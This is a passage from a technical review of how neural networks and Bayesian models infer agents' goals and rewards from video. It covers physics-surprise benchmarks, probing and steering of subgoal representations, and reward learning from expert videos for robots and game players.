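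The efficiency estimate uses the Boltzmann formula, with a rationality parameter between 0.2 and 0.8. A move that wastes two steps is a fifth as likely as the best move when the parameter is 0.8, and two thirds as likely when it is 0.2. An agent that keeps wasting steps soon gets a low estimate, so its next detour is not very surprising.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the model much of what the networks had to learn:

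- The model read the identity and position of every agent and object from data files instead of finding them in the video. It could also work out the agent's actions reliably from these files.
- It had the rules of the world, including what a key does to a lock, and a planner to find the shortest route.
- Its list of possible goals contained only objects, and a built-in rule excluded objects that the agent could not reach.
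- The researchers tuned its judgements of plausibility on 220 artificial episodes. The benchmark's background films could not serve for this because they contain no implausible behaviour.

The data files may not be essential, since a variant that first converted 3D images into a similar description did about as well. The list of goals matters more because it doesn't include places, so the model's 99.7% on preference does not show that it can distinguish liking an object from liking a place. The model does infer from unlabelled behaviour which object an agent prefers and how efficient the agent is. Eight films are enough for this when the model starts with knowledge of how the world works and what kinds of things an agent might want.

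All these systems are small by current standards. The transformer had about 770,000 parameters, so its failures are weak evidence about what a large modern network could learn from the same films. The limited evidence from slightly later is similar. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reports that Li and colleagues added more tasks in 2024 and again found that neural networks had limited ability to attribute goals.

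### Surprise at impossible events

Much larger video models have done well on similar-looking tests about physics. V-JEPA, a model from Meta, learns from video without actions, rewards or names. Its encoder turns video into a compact internal description, and its predictor fills in the description of whatever the researchers have hidden. Because the model predicts this description rather than every pixel, it can ignore details that are hard to predict and unimportant.

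Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave V-JEPA a version of the violation-of-expectation test. They used pairs of films that differed in a single event. In one film of a pair, for example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. V-JEPA predicted what would come next, and the researchers measured its prediction error $E$ in each film. The surprise score for a pair is

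$$S=E_{\text{impossible}}-E_{\text{possible}},$$

and the model is correct if $S$ is positive.

V-JEPA was correct for 98% of pairs in a test set called IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. It did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but hardly better than an untrained network when they collided or passed through each other. For every model in the comparison, the researchers reported the best result across several lengths of preceding video, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

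Models did much worse on *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder set of films with changing shadows and sometimes a moving camera. People got 96% of these right. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer V-JEPA model, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%, barely better than guessing.

Su and colleagues tested whether the kind of video was the problem. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50%. Another model, trained on 128 hours of online tutorials, scored 54%, although it had scored above 70% on every kind of event that Garrido and colleagues tested in IntPhys.

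There may have been too few infant recordings. They total 472 hours, which is less than six weeks of a child's life at 12 waking hours a day. The recordings also leave out what the children felt and how they chose to move. Su and colleagues suggest that a learner may need to connect its own movements with what it sees.

Training on more infant video has not yet solved the problem. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) trained a model on recordings from BabyView, a collection of about 868 hours. At the end of training, it scored about 50% on one set of physics films and in the mid-50s on IntPhys. It had processed only about a hundredth as many clips as a large V-JEPA model, so this too is a weak test of what a model could learn from infants' visual experience.

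Xu and Cai's more important contribution was to check where in the picture the surprise occurred. If a model has learned that objects do not vanish, its prediction error should rise where an object vanished rather than elsewhere. They marked the place and time of each violation and calculated the surprise score there as well as over the whole video.

The two scores often disagreed. On films that tested whether objects move along continuous paths, the model from Su and colleagues was correct about 80% of the time when scored over the whole film but only 54% when scored at the violation itself. A large V-JEPA model did better at the violation, with about 73% compared with 68% over the whole film. In one IntPhys pair, three models had larger errors at the critical spot in the *possible* film than in the impossible one, perhaps because an object was moving there and movement is harder to predict.

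The same problem could affect the goal tests. Hein and Diepold's transformer got the instrumental films right while predicting the wrong events, and nobody would have known this from its score.

### Why physics is not enough

A perfect score on a physics test would not show that a model can infer goals. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark's preference task, the agent can move equally well to either object, so a model that had learned only physics would predict both test films equally well and score 50%. To do better, it would have to use the agent's earlier choices. An episode can last two minutes, but V-JEPA typically processes three or four seconds of video at a time, so its input would no longer include those choices when the test film began.

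In terms of Markov decision processes, physics tests mainly concern the transition probabilities, while goals concern the reward function. In the trench experiments, for example, infants had to expect the agent to avoid the deeper trench, which they could not have predicted from physics alone.

Knowledge of physics still helps in inferring goals, because inverse planning depends on the rules of movement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote these rules by hand, but a good video model might eventually supply them. V-JEPA can't take an action as input and predict its result, so it would need an extra component before a planner could use it to compare what the agent did with what it might have done.

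### Models that have read about goals

Vision-language models, which learn from text as well as images, can answer questions about what someone in a video wants. But their answers may come from what their training text says about people's goals rather than from the video.

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) presents IntentBench, which includes cartoon films of the kind that developmental psychologists show to infants. Papers about such films usually explain what the agent wants, so a model's training data may include descriptions of the test.

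For many practical purposes, it doesn't matter where the knowledge comes from. Smart glasses that could infer their wearer's goal might offer help without being asked. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Meta on this problem, including a benchmark that supplies the wearer's view and other clues to their goal. In 2025, people choosing from a list of options picked the right goal 93% of the time, and the best model did so 84% of the time. When models had to suggest a goal themselves, they produced a relevant one 55% of the time. A list of options makes the task easier, as does the list of goals in the Bayesian model, because someone else has already worked out what the person might want.

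A broader test shows a larger gap. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues asked 25 models 522 questions about things that a picture or silent video implies but does not show. One question was why a person stops running after a bus. The models answered in their own words, and another model marked the answers against a list of required points.

The best model, GPT-6-astra, got 53.6% of the questions right, and people got 93.1%. Questions about people's intentions, beliefs and social roles were the hardest group for 21 of the 25 models. GPT-6-astra scored 46.1% on them, against 89.1% for people. Without the pictures and videos, it scored 4.8%, so the wording of the questions alone doesn't explain its score.

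Part of the human advantage comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only those on which all the reviewers agreed, about 15% of the original set. This removes ambiguous scenes, but it also means the right answer is whatever the reviewers thought the person in the video wanted, and nobody asked the person. Guo and colleagues say their results on intentions and beliefs measure agreement with human judges, not what the people shown actually intended or believed.

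For questions about intentions and beliefs, Guo and colleagues attributed 39% of failures to missing an important visual clue and 22% to mistaking an object, a person or their role. They attributed only 23% to misjudging the intention itself. Many of the failures therefore happened before the model had the evidence it needed to infer a goal.

The results of letting models examine the material with software tools fit this explanation. On a subset of 388 questions, the tools raised Claude Fable 5.1's overall score from 41.2% to 57.7%, and its score on the social questions by 22 points. The best combination of model and tools reached 59.3%.

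Models are also improving quickly from one version to the next. On the social questions, GPT-6-sol scored 22.4% and its successor, GPT-6.1-sol, scored 36.4%. Claude Opus 5 scored 22.4% and Opus 5.5 scored 34.8%. The gap between models and people is large as of October 2026, but it isn't fixed.

Researchers can test whether a video generator can infer goals, without using words, by giving it the start of a scene and seeing what the agent does next. *SVBench* (2025) evaluates video generators on social reasoning. A generator could still produce a sensible continuation because it was trained on many similar scenes, so the most informative test would give the agent an unusual preference and check whether the continuation is consistent with it.

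### Reconstructing the rules of a game

A video game, unlike a street scene, has an exact record of what is good and bad for the player. In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026) asked language models to reconstruct the rules of nine simple games from recordings of ten frames, each written as a grid of text symbols. The true rules are in a file that lists the objects, their symbols, what happens when two objects meet, and how the game is won or lost. A reader could learn from the last two parts whether touching a goblin is fatal.

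Matching a recording to rules that somebody has already explained is much easier than discovering the rules. In a preliminary task, the models received the player's actions and a description of each candidate game, and only had to say which game the recording came from. The best model, QwQ-32B, averaged about 77.5%. A smaller one, Qwen3-8B, got about 80% when experts had written the descriptions, but only about 45% when it wrote them itself from the games' names.

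For the main task, the researchers varied how much help the models got. At the lowest level, the models received only the grids. At higher levels they also got the grammar of the rule language, then the game's name and a plain English description. A description such as "avoid the goblin" states the danger, so success at that level would not show that a model had learned it from the recording. In the most relevant condition, the models got the list of objects and had to fill in the missing rules for collisions, winning and losing.

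The models wrote the rules either directly or after drafting a diagram of causes and effects. Other language models, acting as judges, compared both versions with the true rules without being told which was which. They chose the diagram-based version in up to 81% of comparisons. This is good evidence for drafting the diagram first, but the better version may still be wrong about what kills the player.

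The other two measures assess how similar the reconstructed rules are to the true ones overall, either as code or as English descriptions. Neither scores the rules about points or death separately. This matters because a small change to the text can reverse which character is in danger. If a model wrote that the goblin dies when it meets the player, when in fact the player dies, nearly all of the file would still match.

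The study therefore doesn't show how reliably language models can work out from a recording what earns points and what kills the player. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-8B, which wrote the rules, are also much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. A clearer test would be to give a frontier model recordings of a new game with meaningless symbols and ask it which symbols the player should touch and which to avoid. The answers would be easy to mark, and the player could die in some recordings and survive in others.

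## Do networks trained only to predict represent the goals of the agents they watch?

A network that predicts what an agent will do next may have to work out what the agent wants, even if nobody trains it to do so. Suppose a figure stands in an open room with a red berry to the north and a blue berry to the east. In half of the films it wants the red one, and in the other half the blue one. At each step it moves towards the berry it wants with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2. A network that ignores goals can do no better than 50:50 on every step. If it keeps track of the evidence, it can do better. After one step north, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.8 that the figure wants the red berry, so the chance of a second step north is

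$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68.$$

After three steps north, the probability of red is 0.98 and the chance of a fourth step north is 0.79. In general, the best possible prediction is

$$P(a_t|h_t)=\sum_g P(g|h_t)\,\pi_g(a_t|s_t),$$

where $h_t$ is everything seen so far and $\pi_g$ is the policy of an agent with goal $g$. Training pushes the network towards the left-hand side, and one way to get there is to compute $P(g|h_t)$, a belief about the goal.

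In this room, each extra step north multiplies the odds of red by four, so a count of steps north minus steps east carries exactly the same information as the belief. A network could instead keep that count without connecting it to berries, and a probe could still decode "red" from it. The count stops working if the berries are in different places in different films, because the network then has to relate the figure's movements to the berries. What the network learns therefore depends on how varied the recordings are. If nobody ever steps on the dark tile, the network can predict the films without representing why they avoid it.

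### Agents that visit colours in order

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google tested the idea in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, using agents that had to visit coloured locations in a set order. Some agents moved around a 7 × 7 grid with eight colours and four walls. Others were simulated four-legged "ants" that moved around a smaller course by applying forces to their eight joints.

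The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards, task descriptions or goals. Each observation in the grid world listed which colour or wall was in every cell, so the network didn't have to find the objects in a picture. It learned by minimising

$$-\sum_t\Big[\ln p(a_t|o_{1:t})+\lambda\ln p(o_{t+1}|o_{1:t})\Big],$$

where $o_t$ is an observation and $\lambda$ sets how much predicting the next observation counts compared with predicting the next action.

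In the grid world, a subgoal was a pair of colours that the agent always visited one after the other. There were four such pairs, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a probe on each of the network's six layers to predict the current subgoal. Accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and jumped to about 50% around the middle layers. The probes also assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the agent moved and its aim became clearer.

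An accuracy of 50% is hard to judge on its own. When an agent has just set off, its first steps may lead towards several colours, so even an ideal observer would often be wrong. It would be useful to compare the 50% with the accuracy of a Bayesian calculation given the same steps.

### Steering the network to a subgoal

The researchers then changed the network's internal activity to see whether its behaviour followed. For each subgoal they trained a matrix $U$ that adjusts the activity $e$ at one layer:

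$$e\leftarrow e+Ue.$$

They trained these controllers on recordings with labelled subgoals and left the rest of the network unchanged. Then they let the network act in the world, switching on the controllers in the order a new task required.

The new task in the grid was hard to solve by copying because it had twelve colours instead of the usual six, and no recording had shown an agent going from one pair to the next in the required order. The steered network still had a high success rate, as did the network that controlled the ant.

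Controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could also read the subgoal from later layers. Longer training generally made the networks easier to steer but made probes near the output less accurate. A goal is therefore not always easiest to read in the layers where changing it has the most effect.

A further experiment removed the labels. A second network, the metacontroller, took as input the first network's activity over a whole recording, including what happened later, and produced adjustments that improved the predictions of the agent's actions. A penalty limited how much information it could pass on. The metacontroller learned to hold one adjustment for many steps before switching to another. These switches matched the agent's changes of subgoal almost perfectly.

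The first network stayed frozen during this stage. When the researchers let both networks learn together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start of a recording. This is good evidence that the division into subgoals came from the earlier training on prediction rather than from the metacontroller's own training.

To learn what the adjustments did, Kobayashi and colleagues let the ant wander under randomly chosen ones and recorded which colours it reached. They then reused an adjustment that had led to blue, switching it on partway through a new run. The ant reached the chosen colour in 36% of runs, compared with 23% without the adjustment. In a second test, the ant had to go to one colour straight after another, an order that never occurred in its training recordings. Using the adjustments raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

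These effects are real but modest, since most of the steered runs still failed. The steered runs were compared with unsteered ones, so some of the gain could come from disturbing the ant's current course. Applying the adjustment for a different colour would be a stricter control.

The adjustments were more useful when a program could choose among them by trial and error. It learned the new sequence even though it was rewarded only for completing the whole thing. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which started with about a one-in-a-million chance of success on any attempt, never learned it. Because this stage used rewards, it shows that the subgoals are useful building blocks for learning, but not that a system could learn which goals to pursue by watching.

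The probes covered only subgoals, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network represented what the agents were avoiding. In both worlds, stepping on a colour out of turn ended the episode. Walls in the grid only blocked the agent, like the solid block in the berry film, but the ant's walls, like the dangerous tile, ended the episode if the ant entered one. Recordings of one agent among both kinds of wall could be used to test whether a network trained on prediction distinguishes them.

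### Intentions without actions

Kobayashi and colleagues' networks learned from recorded actions, which ordinary video lacks. Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, used intentions in place of actions. Their network estimates $V(s,s_+,z)$, which is how often an agent that starts in state $s$ and tries to achieve $z$ can expect to be in state $s_+$ later, with later visits counting for less. In their experiments, the intention $z$ was always to reach some state picked from the recordings.

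Each training step takes two successive frames, $s$ and $s'$, and picks an intention and a possible outcome at random. The program first estimates whether the step helped with the intention:

$$A=r_z(s)+\gamma V(s',z,z)-V(s,z,z),$$

where $r_z$ is 1 in the desired state and 0 elsewhere. If $A$ is positive, the step looks like something an agent with that intention would do. The program then moves $V(s,s_+,z)$ towards

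$$\mathbf{1}(s=s_+)+\gamma V(s',s_+,z),$$

where the first term is 1 if the agent is already in the outcome state and 0 otherwise. Steps that look helpful get more weight, for instance nine times as much as the others. In the berry film, a step towards the berry would thus count mainly as evidence about agents that want the berry.

The program picks the intentions itself. It learns what would tend to happen if an agent wanted the berry, the corner or any other state, but it doesn't infer which of these the agent in the recording wanted. In inverse planning terms, it supplies something like the planner, but not the step that compares the planner's predictions with the recording.

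Chance events are a problem for this method because it evaluates each step by its outcome. If a figure runs across an icy ledge and happens not to slip, the method treats the step as a good way to reach the berry. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards optimism and found that it did little harm in their experiments, but those experiments did not test whether the network could recognise dangers.

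The researchers tested the network by using what it had learned as a starting point for reinforcement learning. They collected about 90 minutes of YouTube footage for each of four Atari games, including one video filmed by pointing a phone at the screen. A game-playing program then learned from about 30 minutes of play with actions and rewards. Starting from the network's features improved the program's final performance by a large margin in three of the four games.

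When the researchers replaced the many intentions with only the intention of whoever produced the data, performance fell in large simulated mazes but not in medium ones. Using many intentions therefore seems to help with long routes. The YouTube result is weaker evidence about goals, because the rewards came from the later stage and Atari games usually show the score on screen.

*Learning Goals from Failure* (Epstein and Vondrick, 2021) instead trained a network on videos in which people's actions go wrong, with labels marking when this happens. Failures are informative because what a person was trying to do differs from what happened, while in a recording of success the two are the same. The network predicted the goals behind failed actions about as well as, or better than, networks trained on large labelled collections of successful ones. But the labels also come close to marking dangers,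 so this method needs more supervision than later methods that learn from video alone.

### Codes for what changed

Latent-action models try to recover the missing actions. An inverse model $g$ looks at two successive states and produces a short code, $z_t=g(s_t,s_{t+1})$. A forward model $p$ then uses the code and the past to predict the next state, and both networks learn to reduce the error

$$\left\|s_{t+1}-p(s_{0:t},z_t)\right\|_1.$$

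Researchers limit what the code can hold so that the network can't simply copy the whole next frame into it.

In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on a large collection of YouTube videos, adding noise to the codes or making them sparse. To check whether the codes simply copied the next frame, they spliced unrelated videos together. Prediction errors at least doubled at the cuts, so the codes could not have contained complete copies.

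The codes represented movement at a particular place in the picture. When the researchers took the codes from a video of a man walking left and applied them to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and began to move left. In a scene with two people, the only one who started to walk was the one standing where the man had been. A code like this captures a movement but not its purpose, since the man may have been walking left to catch a bus or to get away from a dog.

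The model can still be useful for planning. Garrido and colleagues trained a small controller to turn known robot commands into codes, and the model then planned arm movements about as well as one trained on commands from the start. In these tests the researchers supplied the goal as a picture.

In *CLAW*, Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) used a different method to stop the codes from containing the next frame. Their forward model also predicts the next frame from the code alone. Whenever this prediction succeeds, training changes the inverse model to make it harder. The codes keep information about the movement because the main prediction, which also uses the current frame, still needs it.

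They tested the codes by imitating expert videos of Crafter, a survival game seen from above. Their program learned to predict the expert's codes and then looked up the most similar codes in a small set of recordings with known actions. It collected wood in 86% of trials, compared with 25% for random play. But the expert videos were chosen because they showed wood being collected, so the program didn't have to infer the expert's goal.

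The model can predict moves that are impossible in the game, a limitation that matters especially for inferring dangers. In one test, the character stood below a water tile, which it could not enter. Given the code for moving up, the model drew the character moving onto the tile and turned the water into sand. Ayalew and colleagues explain that the model learns what transitions look like, not which ones are possible. When a player tries to walk into water, nothing moves, so the video looks almost the same as when the player does nothing. They think that learning which actions are blocked would probably require interacting with the world.

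The codes also mix the agent's actions with changes in its surroundings. In Crafter, nightfall affected the codes even when the player was idle. Such a model may have just as much trouble distinguishing a figure that jumps into a hole from one that the wind blows in, although only the jump is evidence about what the figure wants.

### Probes for reward

Earlier work looked directly for information about rewards inside networks. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on recordings of a weak, partly trained player in nine Atari games. The recordings included actions but no rewards. The researchers then trained probes on a smaller set of recordings, with the rewards marked, to predict whether a reward occurred in each state.

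The networks whose probes did best also tended to produce the best game-playing programs, and the correlation was very unlikely to be due to chance. A probe took ten minutes to train, so probing was a quick way to compare methods. The probes scored from about 53 to 68 out of 100 on a measure that balances misses and false alarms.

These probes tested only for positive rewards, so they could not show whether the networks represented penalties. They also needed examples with the rewards marked. A probe could easily read rewards from a network that represented exploding enemies, even if the network had never linked the explosions to anything a player wanted. Zhang and colleagues used the probes to choose features for later learning, a purpose that doesn't depend on that link.

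### Why a good probe score may mislead

Probe scores can reflect the surroundings as well as what the network represents about behaviour. Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, trained probes to recover a robot's actions from the internal activity of ten kinds of network. Networks trained on video did far better than those trained on single images when the tasks were new. In a test set with only four fixed scenes, the image networks did nearly as well, possibly because their probes could use how the scene looked.

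Training on actions raised the probe score of one video network, V-JEPA 2, from 0.46 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Shuffling the actions during training lowered the score to 0.18, so the improvement depended on matching each movement with the right action. But using features trained on correctly matched actions to control a simulated robot gave no clear overall gain in unfamiliar conditions.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, found an even larger gap between probes and performance. Their models learned from recordings with actions and had to plan how to push a block into position. The planner tried many sequences of actions and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal, measuring closeness in the model's internal activity. The researchers compared a basic model with versions that also had to predict actions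 during training:

| Training | Agreement with real distances | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| Also predicts the action between two frames | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| Also predicts the action that leads towards a goal | 0.41 | 92.7% |

The last model had both extra tasks. Agreement is the rank correlation between the model's distances to the goal and the real distances, over 64 random plans for each of 30 problems. Success varied by 43 percentage points, while the probe scores for the state, the action and the action towards the goal varied by at most 0.03.

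The researchers explain the results by arguing that a model can contain the right information but arrange it so that a bad plan looks close to the goal. Their measure of agreement only partly supports this, because the second and third models scored almost the same on it but differed by 29 points in planning. The researchers also trained each model only once, and those results came after a single pass through the data. After ten passes, the gap between the basic model and the best one shrank to 2.7 points, so much of the original difference was in how quickly the models became useful.

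Wang and colleagues studied planners rather than observers, but their result still weakens the case for judging a network by what probes can read from it. A probe might read a goal equally well from two networks that watch agents, even if that information affects one network's predictions much more than the other's.

### Could a goal have a recognisable signature?

Some philosophers doubt that there is anything definite for a probe to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is goal-directed.

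First, goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. Second, different systems can pursue the same goal through quite different internal processes, so there is no reason to expect a common signature. Third, part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow does not need an internal representation of cheese.

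In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and these did no better than chance.

This experiment has little bearing on the work with coloured locations. Reordering a network's units changes its list of weights without changing what it computes, so raw weights are especially hard to compare across networks. Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained each probe on the activity of one network, whose units stayed in the same order. They also probed for the goals of the agents in the recordings, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard are concerned with a network's own goals. The experimenters had set the agents' tasks, so they knew the correct answers.

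The point about detail is harder to dismiss. In the grid recordings, the second colour of a pair always followed the first. An agent might want both colours, or only the second, with the first as a necessary stop. Both descriptions fit every recording and the label "subgoal". The probe learns to find whatever category the researchers chose, so its success can't show that the agent or the network divides the task in the same way. The metacontroller is better evidence of how the task is divided because it found the boundaries between subgoals without labels, but it doesn't settle which colours the agent wants.

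### How much steering can settle

Steering addresses the worry that a probe has found information the network never uses. But a controller trained on labelled examples might teach the network a new response instead of using a goal it already represents. This is less likely because the rest of the network stayed frozen and adjustments found without labels also had some effect.

Researchers could run a cleaner test without training a controller. They could save the network's internal activity while it processes a recording of an agent heading for red, then copy that activity in while it processes a recording of an agent heading for blue. If the network represents the agent's goal and uses it, the predicted path should turn towards red. It should do so even when red lies in a different direction in the two recordings, which would rule out the possibility that the copied activity encodes only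 a count of steps north and east.

The corresponding experiment for the dark tile would be to find the activity that makes a network predict detours and switch it off. If the network then predicted that the figure walks straight across, this would show that it had learned something specific about the tile, but the result could be the same whether the tile hurts the figure or blocks it. It would not show that the network treated the tile as passable either, since the Crafter model predicted a walk across water by turning the water into sand.

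## Can a reward learned from video teach a robot or a game player the task?

A more practical test of what a system has learned from recordings is to train a robot or a game-playing program on the inferred reward and count how often the learner completes the task. The learner can discover what its actions do by trying them, so the recordings only have to supply the goal.

### When the recording leaves out the actions

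Behaviour cloning needs recorded actions to copy, and most IRL methods need them too. These IRL methods compare the expert's average reward with the learner's, and the expert's average can't be calculated from the states alone when the reward $r(s,a)$ depends on the action.

One solution is to guess the actions. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018), a simulated learner moved at random before it saw any demonstration, and recorded what each action did to its body. It used these records to build an inverse dynamics model, $p(a|s_t,s_{t+1})$, which gives the probability of each action from the states before and after it. The learner then picked the most probable action for each change of state in the demonstration, and trained on the results to choose the same actions in the same states.

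The model covers only the learner's body, such as its joint angles, and ignores objects like a ball, so the learner can reuse it for other tasks. The random practice can also happen somewhere safe, which would matter for a self-driving car. If the learner can practise again after the demonstration, it tries out its clone, adds the results to its records and improves its guesses. But the method doesn't estimate what the demonstrator wanted. It also assumes that the demonstrator's body works like the learner's, and the clone it produces is as fragile as any other.

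The alternative is to leave actions out of the reward and make it depend on a state and the state that follows it, as Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) did in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*. Their method, GAIfO, trains a discriminator against a learner as GAIL does, but the discriminator judges changes of state, $D(s,s')$, instead of states and actions. It needs pairs of states because single states can be ambiguous. For example, a runner who circles a track clockwise passes through the same places as one who runs anticlockwise, and only the changes in position show the direction.

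In simulation, GAIfO did about as well as methods that were given the expert's actions. Different policies can produce the same changes of state. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on the world as the expert. But it makes the reward less useful for inferring what an agent wants, because the reward can't represent a preference between two actions that look the same, such as gripping a cup tightly and gripping it gently.

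### How probable the next frame is

Adversarial training is often unstable, because the discriminator may pick up on details that have nothing to do with the task. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the discriminator with a video model. Their method, VIPER, trains the model to predict expert videos and then freezes it. While the learner practises, its reward at each step is

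$$r_t=\ln p(x_{t+1}|x_{1:t})+\beta\, r_t^{\text{explore}},$$

where $x_t$ is the frame at time $t$. The first term is high when the model considers the next frame likely, given the frames before it. The second is a bonus for exploring.

Without the bonus, the learner would look for the single most probable video, which may be unlike anything an expert does. Escontrela and colleagues compare this to flipping a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 400 tails. The bonus encourages the learner to reproduce the whole range of expert behaviour.

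If each action always has the same result, no two actions share a result, and the model is accurate, the first term equals the logarithm of how often the expert takes that action. This is the reward $\log\pi(a|s)$ again, which describes what an agent tends to do but not why. VIPER therefore shows how well a learner can perform by using knowledge of what an expert's videos look like.

A reward learned from video can teach simulated robots and game players to perform well. Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 simulated tasks: 15 in which a body has to balance or move, 7 Atari games and 6 tasks for a robot arm. The learners never received the real rewards, but they came close to expert performance on the body tasks and Atari games. On the arm tasks, they did better than a program trained on the real reward, which was given only after a long series of correct actions.

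The real rewards still played a part in making the expert videos for the body tasks and Atari. The researchers trained programs on those rewards, ran each program for 1,000 episodes and chose the videos from the best episodes. They also gave the video model for each of these groups of tasks a label identifying the task shown.

A video model learns to predict everything in the picture, whether or not it matters to the task. In the expert videos of Pong, the opponent's score was always zero. When a learner let the opponent score, the scoreboard showed a number the model had never seen, which made the reward noisy and the learner's play erratic. Hiding the scoreboard helped. In the arm videos, successive frames were so similar that the model gave a high probability to a still arm, and the learners rarely moved. Using only every fourth frame fixed this.

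### Counting later frames as progress

In a video of somebody completing a task, later frames usually show more of the task done. Frame order can therefore label progress without manual annotation, as long as the video shows a success and somebody has cut it to the right length.

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, trained a network to give each frame a score $u$ that rises through the video. If the network sees frames $i$ and $j$ from the same video, the probability it gives to $i$ being the later one is

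$$\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}},$$

and training makes the true order as probable as possible. A lead of 2 points, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

This score is reliable only in places like those in the videos. In a simulated maze, it was high in some areas that the expert had never visited, and a learner that always moved towards higher scores would not necessarily have reached the exit. Yang and colleagues therefore combined it with a discriminator:

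$$r(s)=\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-u(s)}}+\alpha\log\frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)}.$$

The first term rewards progress, and the second rewards staying where an expert might be. With this reward, a real robot arm learned tasks such as opening a drawer and drawing in under two hours each. It swept all the objects off a table, while an arm trained with GAIL left 60% of them.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, trained a network to estimate how far apart two frames are as well as which is later. In a video of $T$ frames, the distance from frame $u$ to frame $v$ is

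$$d_{uv}=\frac{v-u}{T-1}.$$

In a video of 101 frames, the distance from frame 20 to frame 30 is 0.1, and the distance back is −0.1. The backward pairs teach the network to recognise lost progress, even though every video shows a success. Training uses pairs of nearby frames more often, because the learner's reward at each step is the estimated distance from its previous frame to its current one.

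Liu and colleagues justify this with an agent that receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches its goal. If the agent acts optimally and each action has a predictable result, the undiscounted value of its state is minus the number of steps left. Time remaining therefore measures value, not reward. In the berry film, the long route takes five steps, so each would count as 0.2 of the task. The network would learn that the detour leads to the berry, but it couldn't learn why the figure went around the dark tile or how to score a step onto it.

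TimeRewarder was tested on ten simulated arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, with 100 expert videos of each. After 200,000 steps of practice, the arm succeeded almost every time on nine of them. On nine tasks it also did better than an arm trained on the detailed reward that Meta-World's designers wrote by hand.

These learners also received a success signal indicating whether they had completed the task. When Liu and colleagues removed it, no learner succeeded within the 200,000 steps, although some completed part of the task. The progress rewards over an attempt add up to roughly the progress between the first frame and the last, so an arm that nearly finishes gets nearly full credit, whereas the success signal makes finishing worth much more.

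TimeRewarder can also use videos of people. For three tasks, the researchers combined 20 videos of people with one video of the simulated robot, and the robot did much better than with either source alone. The method has trouble with tasks that go back and forth. For example, a hand may look the same when it reaches into a drawer with four steps to go and when it withdraws with one step to go. The network then estimates the average, 2.5 steps, for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several past frames, which would distinguish the two moments.

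In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues trained robot arms on six Meta-World tasks without a success signal. Their network takes a first frame $i$, a present frame $j$ and a goal frame $g$, and estimates the fraction of the way from first frame to goal, $(j-i)/(g-i)$, along with its uncertainty. The reward rises with the estimated fraction and falls with the uncertainty.

PROGRESSOR keeps adjusting this estimate while the arm practises. Training continues on the expert videos as before, but it also pushes the estimate for frames from the arm's own attempts towards 0.9 times its current value. An attempt that looks 80% complete is pushed towards 72%, unless it looks so much like the expert's that the two kinds of training cancel out. The arm outperformed those trained with five earlier methods on most of the tasks. On the simplest task, reaching for a point, its performance peaked early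 and then declined. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the adjustment kept penalising attempts that were already good.

The arms in this experiment practised for 1.5 million steps, seven and a half times as many as TimeRewarder's. A success signal may therefore mainly speed up learning, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Ayalew and colleagues also trained their network on about 1.3 million frames filmed by people working in kitchens, then used it with a real robot arm. The arm had 40 demonstrations of each of four tasks, half of them failures. It learned by copying the recorded actions, so it did not have to work out the movements from video. The network's estimates determined the weight given to each action. On average this worked better than plain cloning or three other reward models, so a reward learned from people can help pick out the useful parts of a robot's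 recordings.

### A scorer trained on sofa assembly

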